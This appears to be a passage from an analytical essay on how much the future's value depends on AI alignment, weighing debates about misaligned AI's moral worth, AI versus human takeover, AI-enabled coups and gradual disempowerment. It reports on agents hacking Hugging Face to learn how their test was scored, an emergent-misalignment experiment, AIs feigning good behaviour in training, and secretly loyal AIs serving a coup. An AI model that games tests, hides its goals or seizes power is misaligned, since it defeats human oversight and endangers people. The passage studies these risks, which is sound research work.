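Surveys suggest that few people today want whole galaxies, but this could change once people have all the comfort they can use, because their remaining wants will be the hardest to satisfy. Reflection might also make their values more scope-sensitive. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with scope-sensitive wants of any kind as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of those competing for distant galaxies, and they might still disagree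 about how to use the galaxies.

The wish to be richer than one's neighbours has no limit, and it causes a similar problem. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that the case for cooperation under abundance assumes that such wishes are weak and that nobody seizes a decisive advantage first. People who expect enormous wealth might compete for position before it arrives, while the institutions they need for bargaining are still incomplete.

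Threats could do even more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less for what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, which would put them at a disadvantage.

Even a small number of threats that people carry out could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose utilitarians use half of all resources for wellbeing while others use 1% to create suffering, and that using all resources for the best wellbeing would be worth 1. If a unit of resources used to create suffering can do 50 times as much harm as a unit used for the best wellbeing does good, the future is worth nothing to the utilitarians. If the ratio is 100, it is worth −0.5. Nobody knows what the ratio would be, and Moorhouse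 and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth. Little public research on threats exists, partly because writing about them could make them more likely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would probably lead to a mostly-great future on every kind of view they consider except linear ones. Total utilitarianism is a linear view, so a total utilitarian, who has the most to gain from trade, can rely on it least. Trade also requires more than one party with power, because someone who controlled everything would have no need to bargain.

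### How far does this raise the share that depends on alignment?

Alignment accounted for about 1.4% of the utilitarian's uncertainty when she gave the best outcome a 5% chance with aligned AI and expected almost nothing otherwise. If she now thinks half of all aligned futures will be compromises worth 0.5, alignment's share rises to about 31%. If she expects compromises in 90% of aligned futures, it rises to about 77%, and the variance claim becomes true for her.

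MacAskill is less optimistic than that. He used to think the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that the arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and that closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. This is a personal judgement that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right, so it isn't specific to total utilitarianism.

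If the utilitarian adopted 7.5% as the average value of aligned futures and kept her other assumptions, alignment would raise the expected value of the future from about 0.01 to 0.075. Alignment would account for about 3% of the variance if that average came from a 7.5% chance of the best outcome and no value otherwise, and about 18% if every aligned future were a modest compromise worth exactly 0.075.

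## Would a future run by misaligned AI be worthless?

The calculations so far have assumed that a future run by misaligned AI would have very little value. The utilitarian gave misaligned AI a 1% chance of producing the best outcome and valued every other outcome at almost nothing. The person with ordinary values expected misaligned futures to average 0.02. If either guess is much too low, less of the future's value depends on alignment than the earlier results suggest.

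Matthew Barnett argues that such guesses often come from picturing a paperclip maximiser rather than the AIs people are likely to build. He wrote *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), the essay that calls alignment work plausibly close to neutral for a total utilitarian. It compares three moral standpoints:

| Standpoint | What matters most | Value of alignment | Value of delaying advanced AI |
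|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, applied to the long term | Filling the universe with happy beings | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear |
| Preserving the human species | That humanity continues to exist | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses any real risk of extinction |
| People alive now or soon | Better and longer lives for them | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the risk of extinction is below about one in three |

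The last two standpoints support alignment because hardly anyone wants to die, so an AI that shares human preferences will probably keep people alive. The two differ on delaying AI, because people alive now would lose the wealth and medicine that advanced AI might bring. Someone who wants above all to preserve the species might accept a cure for ageing a century late if the delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, although billions of people would die waiting. The one-in-three figure comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones, and it depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who are already rich. If it loses value fast, the acceptable risk in Jones's model is much lower, unless AI also lengthens lives.

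Barnett rejects the second standpoint as a prejudice in favour of one species and finds the other two the most convincing. He begins his argument about the first by pointing out that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave the Solar System without a civilisation, while a misaligned AI that did so would probably build one of its own. Bostrom argues for safety by comparing a settled universe with an empty one, so his argument doesn't show how much a utilitarian should prefer human settlers to artificial ones.

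### Could misaligned AIs have good lives?

An AI with a pointless goal may still enjoy pursuing it. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who get real satisfaction from each new paperclip. He compares them to a person who wants a luxury watch. The person's satisfaction may have some moral importance even though the watch has little.

He also expects consciousness to be common among sophisticated minds. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness probably evolved at least twice, in brains with almost no corresponding structures. Many leading theories also describe consciousness in terms of how a mind processes information. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of whatever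 information it makes available to many of its specialised processes at once, which a computer could also do.

This is a good reason not to put the chance of conscious AI near zero, but it's hard to justify a high probability with it. Octopuses and humans both have bodies to protect and nervous systems that evolved to control them, so the two cases are better evidence about animals than about software. A reader of Barnett's essay suggested that many people who work on AI risk would be unmoved because they think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, and of consciousness, joy and friendship as separate things that humans happen to have. If they are right, an AI could become intelligent without acquiring the others, as Soares expects.

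Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at DeepMind, is less confident than Barnett that AIs would feel pleasure and pain. He points out that these feelings seem to help people learn, whereas today's models learn mostly through a separate training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the model according to its score, but the model doesn't receive the score as an input. So it is unclear what in the model would play the part that pain plays in an animal.

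Even if the AIs are conscious, their lives could be bad. Pain seems to have evolved because it controls behaviour effectively, and an indifferent superintelligence might give its worker programs something similar if that made them more useful. The reader who described intelligence as separate from joy and friendship also thought that pain might be too crude for clever workers, but that fear and stress could still be useful to them. So a utilitarian who becomes more confident that AIs will be conscious should widen her range of scores for misaligned futures, but she can't assume that the average will rise.

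Doubt about whether misaligned AIs would be conscious has a limited effect on that average by itself. If she thinks they have a 70% chance of being conscious, she should expect 30% less value from them than if she were certain. Barnett notes that AIs might produce more wellbeing per unit of energy than people do, which could easily make up for this. The larger uncertainty is what they would do with the stars.

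### Would they care less about wellbeing than people do?

A total utilitarian will get most of what she wants only if somebody chooses to produce wellbeing on a very large scale. One argument for alignment is that people are more likely than AIs to do that, since some people are already utilitarians. Barnett considers this the better of the two arguments for alignment he examines, but still weak.

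Few people are utilitarians, and many have preferences that conflict with utilitarianism. Most would rather keep wild habitats natural than change them to reduce animal suffering. When people create conscious beings other than their children, they mostly do it as a means to something else, such as food. An AI that cared less about wilderness might cover protected land with data centres that support huge numbers of conscious minds. Most people would hate this, but a total utilitarian might approve.

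Misaligned AIs may also be less alien than the usual examples suggest. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is good, and Barnett expects those ideas to influence the AIs' goals. In a shorter post, he writes that he is happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would to human children who don't share his exact values. He grants that an AI could understand human ideas of goodness without caring about them.

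In the comments on the essay, Shah answers with a toy model. Suppose an agent could build a million different values from the moral concepts people use, and "Rohin's values" are one of them. Humanity has a thousand of these values, including his, and gives each the same weight. An AI aligned with humanity would then give his values a weight of one in a thousand.

Suppose that a misaligned AI draws its own set of values at random from the same million. If it draws 500, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the set includes his, which would then get a weight of 1 in 500. Their average weight is therefore one in a million. The size of the set makes no difference, because a larger set is more likely to include his values but gives them less weight. So he expects a thousand times as much from the aligned AI, even though hardly any humans share his values.

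The factor of a thousand comes from the assumption that the AI draws its values at random. If human writing made it 10% likely that an AI with a thousand values would include his, aligned AI would be only ten times as good for him. Barnett thinks utilitarianism is a fairly simple idea that many kinds of mind might arrive at. He thinks its weak influence on humans suggests that humans aren't unusually utilitarian, so other minds could easily be more so. He compares it to building pyramids. People aren't obsessed with pyramids, so it wouldn't be surprising if aliens built as many.

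Shah replies that we should ask why any humans are utilitarians. He thinks it matters that people feel pleasure and pain and share the feelings of others, and he sees no particular reason to expect an AI to do both. Barnett answers that an AI would at least be able to model what others feel. He adds that explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, whom he describes as sharing others' feelings less. Shah doesn't think we can learn much about minds that might not share others' feelings at all by comparing humans, nearly all of whom do to some degree.

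Barnett also asks whether the same worry applies to our descendants. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a doctrine 500 years ago, so future generations could abandon it. Shah accepts this risk but expects his values to have more in common with those of future humans, because he shares more background with them. I find Shah's argument stronger. Barnett gives good reasons to think that a misaligned AI could be as utilitarian as people are, but few reasons to think that it is as likely as future humans to be utilitarian. Still, Shah's argument supports only a modest difference between future humans and misaligned AI unless AI values are close to random.

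They disagreed partly because they had different AIs in mind. Late in the discussion, Shah learned that Barnett was imagining AIs built after a lot of alignment work, and said he might agree in some such scenarios. If imperfectly aligned AIs would be fairly kind because of alignment work, their likely kindness is not an argument against doing that work.

### Value by accident and value on purpose

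Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on goods for their own consumption. Whether the AIs producing those goods are conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers are more efficient. The same would be true of AIs producing goods for misaligned AIs, so neither future would obviously contain more conscious workers.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on preventing AI takeover, objects that this leaves out nearly everything a utilitarian cares about. He expects the vast majority of moral value to come from people or AIs who are trying to create it. He thinks only a tiny fraction of computing would go to running the economy, only part of that would involve any experience, and that experience would be far less valuable than experience designed to be good.

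Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose workers use 1% of all computing power, 1% of their computing involves experience, and that experience is 1% as good as the best that the same resources could produce. Its total value is then a millionth of the best attainable. Deliberately spending 1% of all resources on the best wellbeing would achieve a hundredth of the best attainable, which is 10,000 times as much.

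But the millionth produced by accident is still a billion times the value the utilitarian gives a future with ten billion people around each star. If nobody set out to produce wellbeing, the workers would matter far more to her than the people they worked for, and Barnett would be right that she has little reason to care whose goods the workers were making. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone will try to produce wellbeing on a large scale, and whether people are more likely than AIs to try.

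Greenblatt expects some people to think for a very long time, with advice from much cleverer minds, and to reach views similar to his own. He also says that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they call altruism. That is hard to reconcile with Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate that billionaires give away 6% of their investment income each year, although their figure excludes bequests.

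A small group could still end up using most of the computing power. In Greenblatt's example, people who control 10% of resources want to use vast amounts of computation for good, while the other 90% compete for status. The status seekers might bid up the prices of land on Earth or the most beautiful stars to extraordinary levels. Few of them would want raw computing power for status, so the altruists could buy most of it cheaply. The moral trades discussed earlier work the same way, and they too would fail if too many other people wanted the same resources.

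Greenblatt thinks selfishness by itself doesn't favour people or AIs, because both may be selfish. Barnett replies that, to a utilitarian, an AI that fills its computers with intense pleasure for selfish reasons is as good as one that does it for others. That seems right, and it would matter a lot if the AIs wanted pleasure. Greenblatt doubts they would, because he thinks current training is likely to give them preferences about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences.

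He adds that even two agents who want to create good experiences may disagree about which are best. By one agent's standard, the other's favourite experiences could easily be a hundred times less valuable for the same amount of computing. A utilitarian might then score a universe run by a sincerely benevolent AI at 0.01. The same could happen with benevolent people, so this favours alignment only if people's ideas of a good experience are closer to the utilitarian's than the AI's are.

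### Children or PepsiCo?

In 2018, six years before Barnett, Christiano responded to people who feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks they are picturing AI as a child who will go out into the universe and make some strange new form of art. He says it would be just as accurate to picture a corporation. An automated PepsiCo might spread to the stars and keep maximising something like profit long after its last customers were gone.

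Christiano thinks neither comparison is remotely accurate, and uses PepsiCo to show that there is no special reason to believe the hopeful one. He also separates the question of whether an AI's welfare matters from the question of whether it wants good things, which people easily confuse. A suffering AI deserves compassion, but that is no reason to let it decide what happens to other galaxies. He thinks what the AI wants matters far more for the long-term future. If it wants to make a certain kind of object, and the objects happen to be conscious, he still wouldn't expect much value from them, because nobody is trying to make their experiences good.

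This distinction considerably weakens the argument from consciousness. It also makes Christiano worry about both too much sympathy and too little. Developers may soon be able to design AIs to seem sympathetic, and an AI with the aims of PepsiCo could seem more human than people do. Anyone who argued against giving it power would then look deeply immoral.

Christiano uses "aligned" to mean intent-aligned, so an AI that ignores its operator and pursues its own aims is unaligned, however admirable those aims are. Some readers objected that an AI with good values is aligned, which is true in the broader sense of value alignment. Christiano's narrower definition lets him ask whether an AI that nobody had managed to direct could still turn out well.

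He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This is a demanding test. If extinction scores 0 and aligned AI scores 0.8, a good successor has to score at least 0.72. The test is even harder if another worthwhile civilisation could arise after extinction, because an expanding AI might prevent that.

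Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align them. He said that more thought could bring this down to 0% or raise it above 90%. We can see what that range implies by applying it to the person with ordinary values, who gives alignment even odds and expects aligned futures to average 0.8:

| How much of the lost value unaligned AI recovers | Share of variance due to alignment |
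|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 25% in every misaligned future | 87% |
| All of it in a quarter of misaligned futures, none in the rest | 54% |
| 90% in every misaligned future | 11% |

The two middle rows have the same average but very different shares. If an unaligned AI might be either a wonderful successor or an automated PepsiCo, learning that AI is unaligned leaves most of her uncertainty about the future's value unresolved. The loss claim still holds in both rows, because misaligned futures average about 0.22, just over a quarter of the value of aligned ones.

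### Civilisations that hand over control to one another

To show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano describes a deliberately strange way to build one. We simulate the evolution of life on an Earth-like planet until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. Then we show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would be unaligned in his sense, because nobody designed them to do what we want. They might also face less danger than we do. As minds running on fast computers, they wouldn't depend on a healthy planet, and they could keep up better with any AI they built.

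If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would lose its home and gain a new one inside somebody else's simulation. Christiano thinks this reshuffling would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.

Selfish civilisations would keep their own homes and accept new ones as well. To prevent this, Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisation first and handing over control only if its members would do the same for others. With this test, generous civilisations trade places only with one another, but if only one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes about ten times as many resources.

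He also thinks this could appeal to people who care only about the direct effects of their choices, because they can't be sure they aren't the simulated civilisation taking the test now. If they are, being generous might get them out of the simulation.

In the comments, a reader pointed out that a civilisation that would give control to anybody is no better than a random one, so the test must examine whom its members would trust, whom those people would trust in turn, and so on for several steps. We also can't fully simulate a civilisation that is running its own large simulations, unless that civilisation is much smaller than ours. We would have to predict its choices instead, which the reader thought might be as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could try a great many situations and even recruit some of the simulated people to explain the others.

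Christiano calls the scheme hopelessly impractical and the argument for it insane. The argument's more modest point is that a civilisation produced by the same kind of process as ours has about as much claim to the future as we do. I find that plausible, but it gives little support to a similar claim for the AIs that companies are building now, because they come from training on text and tasks rather than from a long history of creatures that had to live together.

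### Choices that stay open

Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because keeping control would give people longer to think before deciding whether to hand over power that they couldn't take back. He regards building a good successor as a plausible backup plan in case alignment proves too difficult.

A reader posting as calebp made the same point in reply to Barnett's essay, arguing that if AIs turn out to matter morally and would use the universe well, people can still let them do so. Barnett answers that this assumes human judgement is special, and that waiting is not neutral either, because people who delay AI will die of old age and be replaced by their descendants. If they develop it sooner, they risk being replaced by AIs but might also live much longer.

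Keeping the choice open is valuable only if the people in control are likely to choose well. Suppose the utilitarian thinks that a certain kind of AI would produce a future worth 0.2, and that there is a 10% chance that people who kept control would eventually hand it over to that AI. The chance of a later handover is then worth 0.02 to her, compared with 0.2 for an immediate one. To prefer human control, she has to expect more than 0.18 in additional value from whatever else people might do.

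Greenblatt expects people with views like his to have substantial power, so he thinks human control would give them a good chance to create AIs with the values they want. He adds that someone with Barnett's low expectations of people should campaign for humanity to hand most resources to a carefully designed successor, rather than settle for whatever AI happens to emerge. The successor would have moral views that people could agree on without knowing their own place in society.

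*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a related argument that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Because this proposal depends on alignment succeeding, it gives no reason to be relaxed about alignment failing.

Christiano's best guess was that the highest-impact question in moral philosophy is which AIs are good successors. A simple example suggests why this question can matter even if alignment makes no difference in expectation. Suppose aligned AI has a 5% chance of producing the outcome a utilitarian considers best. She thinks misaligned AI has either a 10% chance or none, and that the two are equally likely, so her average estimate for misaligned AI is also 5%. If she could learn which is true before choosing between the two kinds of AI,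 the chance of the best outcome would rise to 7.5%.

### What do today's models seem to value?

Arguments about what AIs will want used to rest entirely on analogy. Researchers can now question real models and watch how they behave.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives. They then looked for scores for the outcomes that would explain each model's choices. If a model preferred A to B and B to C but also C to A, no scores could explain all three choices. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and the scores predicted their choices better. This is some evidence that more capable models have coherent preferences.

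Developers would not have chosen some of these preferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A total utilitarian counts everyone's wellbeing equally, so these results count against the idea that training on human writing is enough to produce utilitarian values. However, people are often partial too, and Barnett claims only that AIs may be no less utilitarian than people are. The model also had to pick one of two options, so it would appear to have a preference even if it would otherwise have called them equal.

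Another experiment shows how easily a model's apparent values can change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans, offered harmful advice and acted deceptively.

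This effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model seems to have responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. In a version of the work published in *Nature* in January 2026, they report misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

These results partly support Barnett. The retrained model's answers sounded like those of a villain in a human story, not those of an AI with an alien goal such as making paperclips. This suggests that human concepts shape what a model becomes when training goes wrong. But human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and an AI that learned its aims from our idea of a villain could produce a future worse than an empty universe.

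AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes seem to behave more like PepsiCo. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month and reported that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

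Training that rewards high scores naturally produces an interest in scores, which has little to do with anyone's wellbeing. If scores were a superintelligence's final goal, its future might be as worthless as one full of paperclips. But the agents were taking a test at the time, so they may have investigated how it worked only in order to do well. They may have quite different interests outside tests, like a student who obsesses over the marking scheme only during an exam.

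### Why this doesn't tell us what a superintelligence would want

The models in all of these experiments have little power and few options. A model that prefers saving two lives to saving one may have no settled preference about what to do with a galaxy, because its training never required it to form one. Two agents with different values can also make the same choice in nearly every familiar situation and still want to use other stars in completely different ways, as Carlsmith shows for people when discussing fragility.

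Developers would also train a superintelligence further than today's models, probably with methods that don't exist yet, and training on 6,000 examples was enough to change GPT-4o's answers about humanity. If a superintelligence had competing drives, its final aims would depend on how it resolved the conflicts between them, and answers to short questions reveal little about that. It might also understand that people were testing it and answer accordingly. So whether a model's answers today are villainous or kind, its successors may turn out differently.

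Estimating the value of misaligned futures from the average model is also difficult because, as Greenblatt points out, the relevant preferences are those of AIs that succeed in seizing power. For example, 90 out of 100 possible AIs might be fairly kind and each have a 1% chance of taking over, while the other ten are ruthless and each have a 50% chance. Ruthless AIs would then carry out about 85% of takeovers, even though nine in ten of the AIs that researchers could have tested were kind.

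## Does it matter more who directs an aligned AI?

The value of an aligned future depends on who directs the AI. The person with ordinary values has so far expected aligned futures to average 0.8, with little spread. Her estimate makes sense if many people share control of AI, but she might score a future under a single ruler far lower.

Suppose she gives one-person rule a 25% chance if AI is aligned. She expects it to be worth 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and keeps her other numbers. Alignment's share of the variance then falls from 92% to 64%. Learning who directs the AI, in the cases where it is aligned, would remove another 22%. The table shows how the two shares change with her assumptions, all of them invented:

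| Chance that AI is aligned | Chance of one-person rule, if aligned | Average value of one-person rule | Share due to alignment | Share due to who directs AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | n/a | 92% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.2 | 64% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 44% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% | 55% |
| 90% | 25% | 0.2 | 27% | 46% |

In the last two rows, who directs the AI matters more than whether it is aligned. In the fourth row, a future under a sole ruler is on average no better than an empty universe. In the fifth, someone is already fairly sure that AI will be aligned, so most of her uncertainty is about what people will do with it.

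One-person rule has only a small chance of leading to a future that a total utilitarian would value highly, because few people share her values and a sole ruler has no need to trade with her.

### Would a typical AI be better than a typical person?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, first compares a randomly chosen person with a typical future AI, before either has taken power. He expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better than the person.

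His reason is what each of them gets rewarded for. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from behaving badly when nobody catches them. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI, and they can monitor its behaviour, and even its thinking, far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson thinks the results are already visible, since today's models seem to him much more patient, honest and selfless than people. (Tests of models' preferences give a more mixed picture.)

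Davidson also thinks this could change. As AIs become more capable than the people checking their work, developers may mistakenly reward them for pretending to have done a good job. Future AIs will probably also get much more of their training from automated tasks, such as writing software, in which the reward depends on finishing the task. This could produce an AI with a strong desire to stay on schedule and avoid unnecessary work, which might waste much of the universe if it took over. He still expects such an AI to create a lot of value, because developers would also have trained it somewhat to be kind and honest.

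### What a takeover reveals about the ruler

Greenblatt points out that the AIs that matter are those that succeed in seizing power. If an AI takes over, its developers have probably tried and failed to align it. The same reasoning applies to people, since a person who takes over is probably more ruthless than most.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the comparison. Suppose an evaluator scores the values of people and AIs, giving higher scores to values they consider better. People average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. AIs average 60, but with a standard deviation of 30, because we know much less about what they will want. Both sets of scores are normally distributed, and any person or AI that scores below 30 will seize power if they can.

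About 2% of people and 16% of AIs score below 30. The people in this group average 26 and the AIs average 14, so an AI that takes over is considerably worse than a person who does, even though the typical AI is better than the typical person. This is because AIs' values vary more, so those that score below 30 tend to fall further below it. If people's values varied as much, the people below 30 would average 12, slightly worse than the AIs.

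Davidson uses a graph with a cutoff like this one, but says it isn't quite the right way to think about takeover. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want to do with the world. An AI with good goals but without that respect might take over to do good. Its takeover would show that developers had failed to make it accept human control, but would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good goals.

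To allow for this, suppose that the least restrained 2% of people and 16% of AIs take over, whatever their values. The result then depends on how strongly restraint and good values go together:

| Correlation between restraint and good values | Average human ruler | Average AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for both (the same as a cutoff on values) | 26 | 14 |
| 0.8 for both | 31 | 23 |
| 0.3 for both | 43 | 46 |
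| 0.8 for people, 0.3 for AIs | 31 | 46 |

The last row is closest to the view of Davidson, who leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He thinks people who seize power are likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate others. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. But he allows that many rulers are cruel mainly because cruelty helps them keep power, so a ruler with amazing technology and no rivals might behave better. He also thinks an AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

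### Why many readers preferred the human ruler

Davidson's Forethought note drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write. One reader said that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation than AI takeover. After reading Davidson's arguments, this reader shared that view, though with significant uncertainty.

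Another reader thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. The difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its goals will be if it does. This reader expected failure to make an AI accept control to be highly correlated with failure to give it good goals, because whatever causes the first will probably also cause the second. Nobody has measured this correlation, and it can't be measured directly until an AI is capable of taking over.

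The good behaviour of today's models may also be poor evidence. A sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns the reward and preserves its ability to pursue those goals later. If so, developers can't tell from its behaviour which goals training has produced, and they should expect a lower average and an even wider spread.

Readers of the Forethought note also disputed Davidson's claim that AIs will want things that people can understand. One pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their developers didn't intend, such as identifying measuring rulers instead of tumours. Someone else replied that an unintended goal can still be understandable, and the first reader agreed. But an understandable goal may be worth nothing, since an AI that filled space with rulers would be no better than one that filled it with paperclips.

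For someone with ordinary values, the most important argument may be that a misaligned AI is more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone. Hardly any competent person wants human extinction, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. A reader objected that past dictators spared people partly because they needed their help, while a ruler with superhuman AI wouldn't need anyone and might find that AIs made better friends and admirers. Both sides were guessing how someone with more power than any person has ever had would behave. But even a terrible ruler who left people alive would leave some chance of a later recovery.

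To someone who cares about the scale of outcomes, what happens in other galaxies matters more than what happens in ours. One reader suggested that tyrants mostly care about what is near them and rarely have strong preferences about distant places, so most of the universe might turn out well even if life close to the ruler was miserable. In that case, a human dictator could be far better for a utilitarian than for the people living under him. Another reader thought a ruler would more likely send out machines to collect all the matter within reach and store its energy, so that he could stay alive for as long as physics allows, leaving almost nothing that a utilitarian values.

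### How could a small group seize power?

Davidson's comparison affects the value of alignment only to the extent that a human takeover is likely. He explained how one could happen in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, just after publishing a paper on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The interview assumes that developers have largely solved alignment, so AIs do what the people in charge of them ask.

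Even dictators have always needed other people to collect taxes, carry guns and run offices, and those people can refuse or change sides. If AIs do this work and obey one person, that person no longer needs anyone else's cooperation.

Davidson thinks this dependence could disappear first inside an AI company. Developing the best models is so expensive that few companies can afford it, and governments might merge the remaining projects for security or safety. The first company to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Today, hundreds of people work on each leading model, and some would probably notice and report an attempt to misuse it. Once AIs do the research, the head of the company could decide almost alone what the next model will be like.

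He could use that position to put AIs to work on a plan to seize power. Davidson estimates that secretly using 1% of the company's computing power would be like having a million very capable people work on the plan. He could also give the AIs a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users and respect the law while looking for chances to help him. Because each generation of AIs would help build the next, the loyalty could spread to models that governments, armies and businesses come to rely on.

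From there, 80,000 Hours' guest sees three routes to ruling a country:

- **Military coup:** someone takes illegitimate control of the existing armed forces, perhaps through a hidden weakness in their AI systems.
- **Self-built force:** a group uses AI to develop its own weapons and economic power until it can overthrow the government.
- **Autocratisation:** an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela after about 40 years of fairly healthy democracy.

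The main reason for doubt is that so many things have to go right for the plotters. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, but mostly outside mature democracies. Davidson answers that AI could create new weaknesses in democracies' armed forces, so their good record may not last. That is a fair reason to distrust the record, but his scenario also requires one project to get far ahead, one person to control it, and AIs that will carry out illegal orders. If each of these had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be less than 3%. They probably aren't independent, since automating research would both widen the lead and remove the employees who might object.

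A would-be ruler also has to trust his AIs. If they only appear to be loyal, he may give them control of the army, which they could then use to take power themselves. Because an attempted human takeover could end in an AI takeover, the two risks are harder to treat separately.

### How could people lose influence without a coup?

People could also lose control of the future without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't work without human labour and thought. AI could remove the need for human labour and thought, which would also weaken people's ability to steer these systems.

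In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mostly because companies need their work. If AIs do the work better and more cheaply, companies will no longer need people's work, and people will lose the income that gave companies a reason to serve them. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, so even managers who would prefer to keep people in charge have a reason to give AIs more authority. People could also notice the problem late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

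Governments have had similar reasons to look after their citizens, because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and a state that relied on taxes from AI companies could become similar. If it also had automated police and armed forces, it would have less to fear from protests, and there would be nobody to refuse an order to suppress them.

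Culture has a cruder safeguard. Ideologies that ruined their communities tended to disappear with them. AIs that create and spread ideas among themselves could keep such an ideology going no matter how much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one could just move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend less on employers but more on the state, at a time when the state needed them less. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also pay to influence laws and public opinion in their favour.

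All of this could happen even if every AI system were aligned in the sense used here and did what its user asked, and every user had a sensible reason for asking. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

How bad the result would be depends on how far the process went and who is judging. In the milder version, people are richer than ever but control a shrinking share of an economy that increasingly serves AIs. Someone with scope-insensitive values might still score this future at 0.8, while a utilitarian's score would depend on what the AIs did with the resources people didn't control. In the severe version, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live, and humanity could die out. If the person with ordinary values expects a quarter of aligned futures to end this way, and considers those futures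 as worthless as misaligned ones, alignment's share of the variance falls from 92% to 56%.

### Would people let it happen?

A society might resist becoming irrelevant. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks they treat technology as what drives events and leave out most of the conflict and organised resistance it would provoke. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists.

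This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies have worked because employers and governments needed the people who took part, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Resistance therefore seems much more likely to succeed if it starts early, while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička himself argues that the range of possible futures is wider, not that it is safer, and for an evaluator that means more variance within the aligned group.

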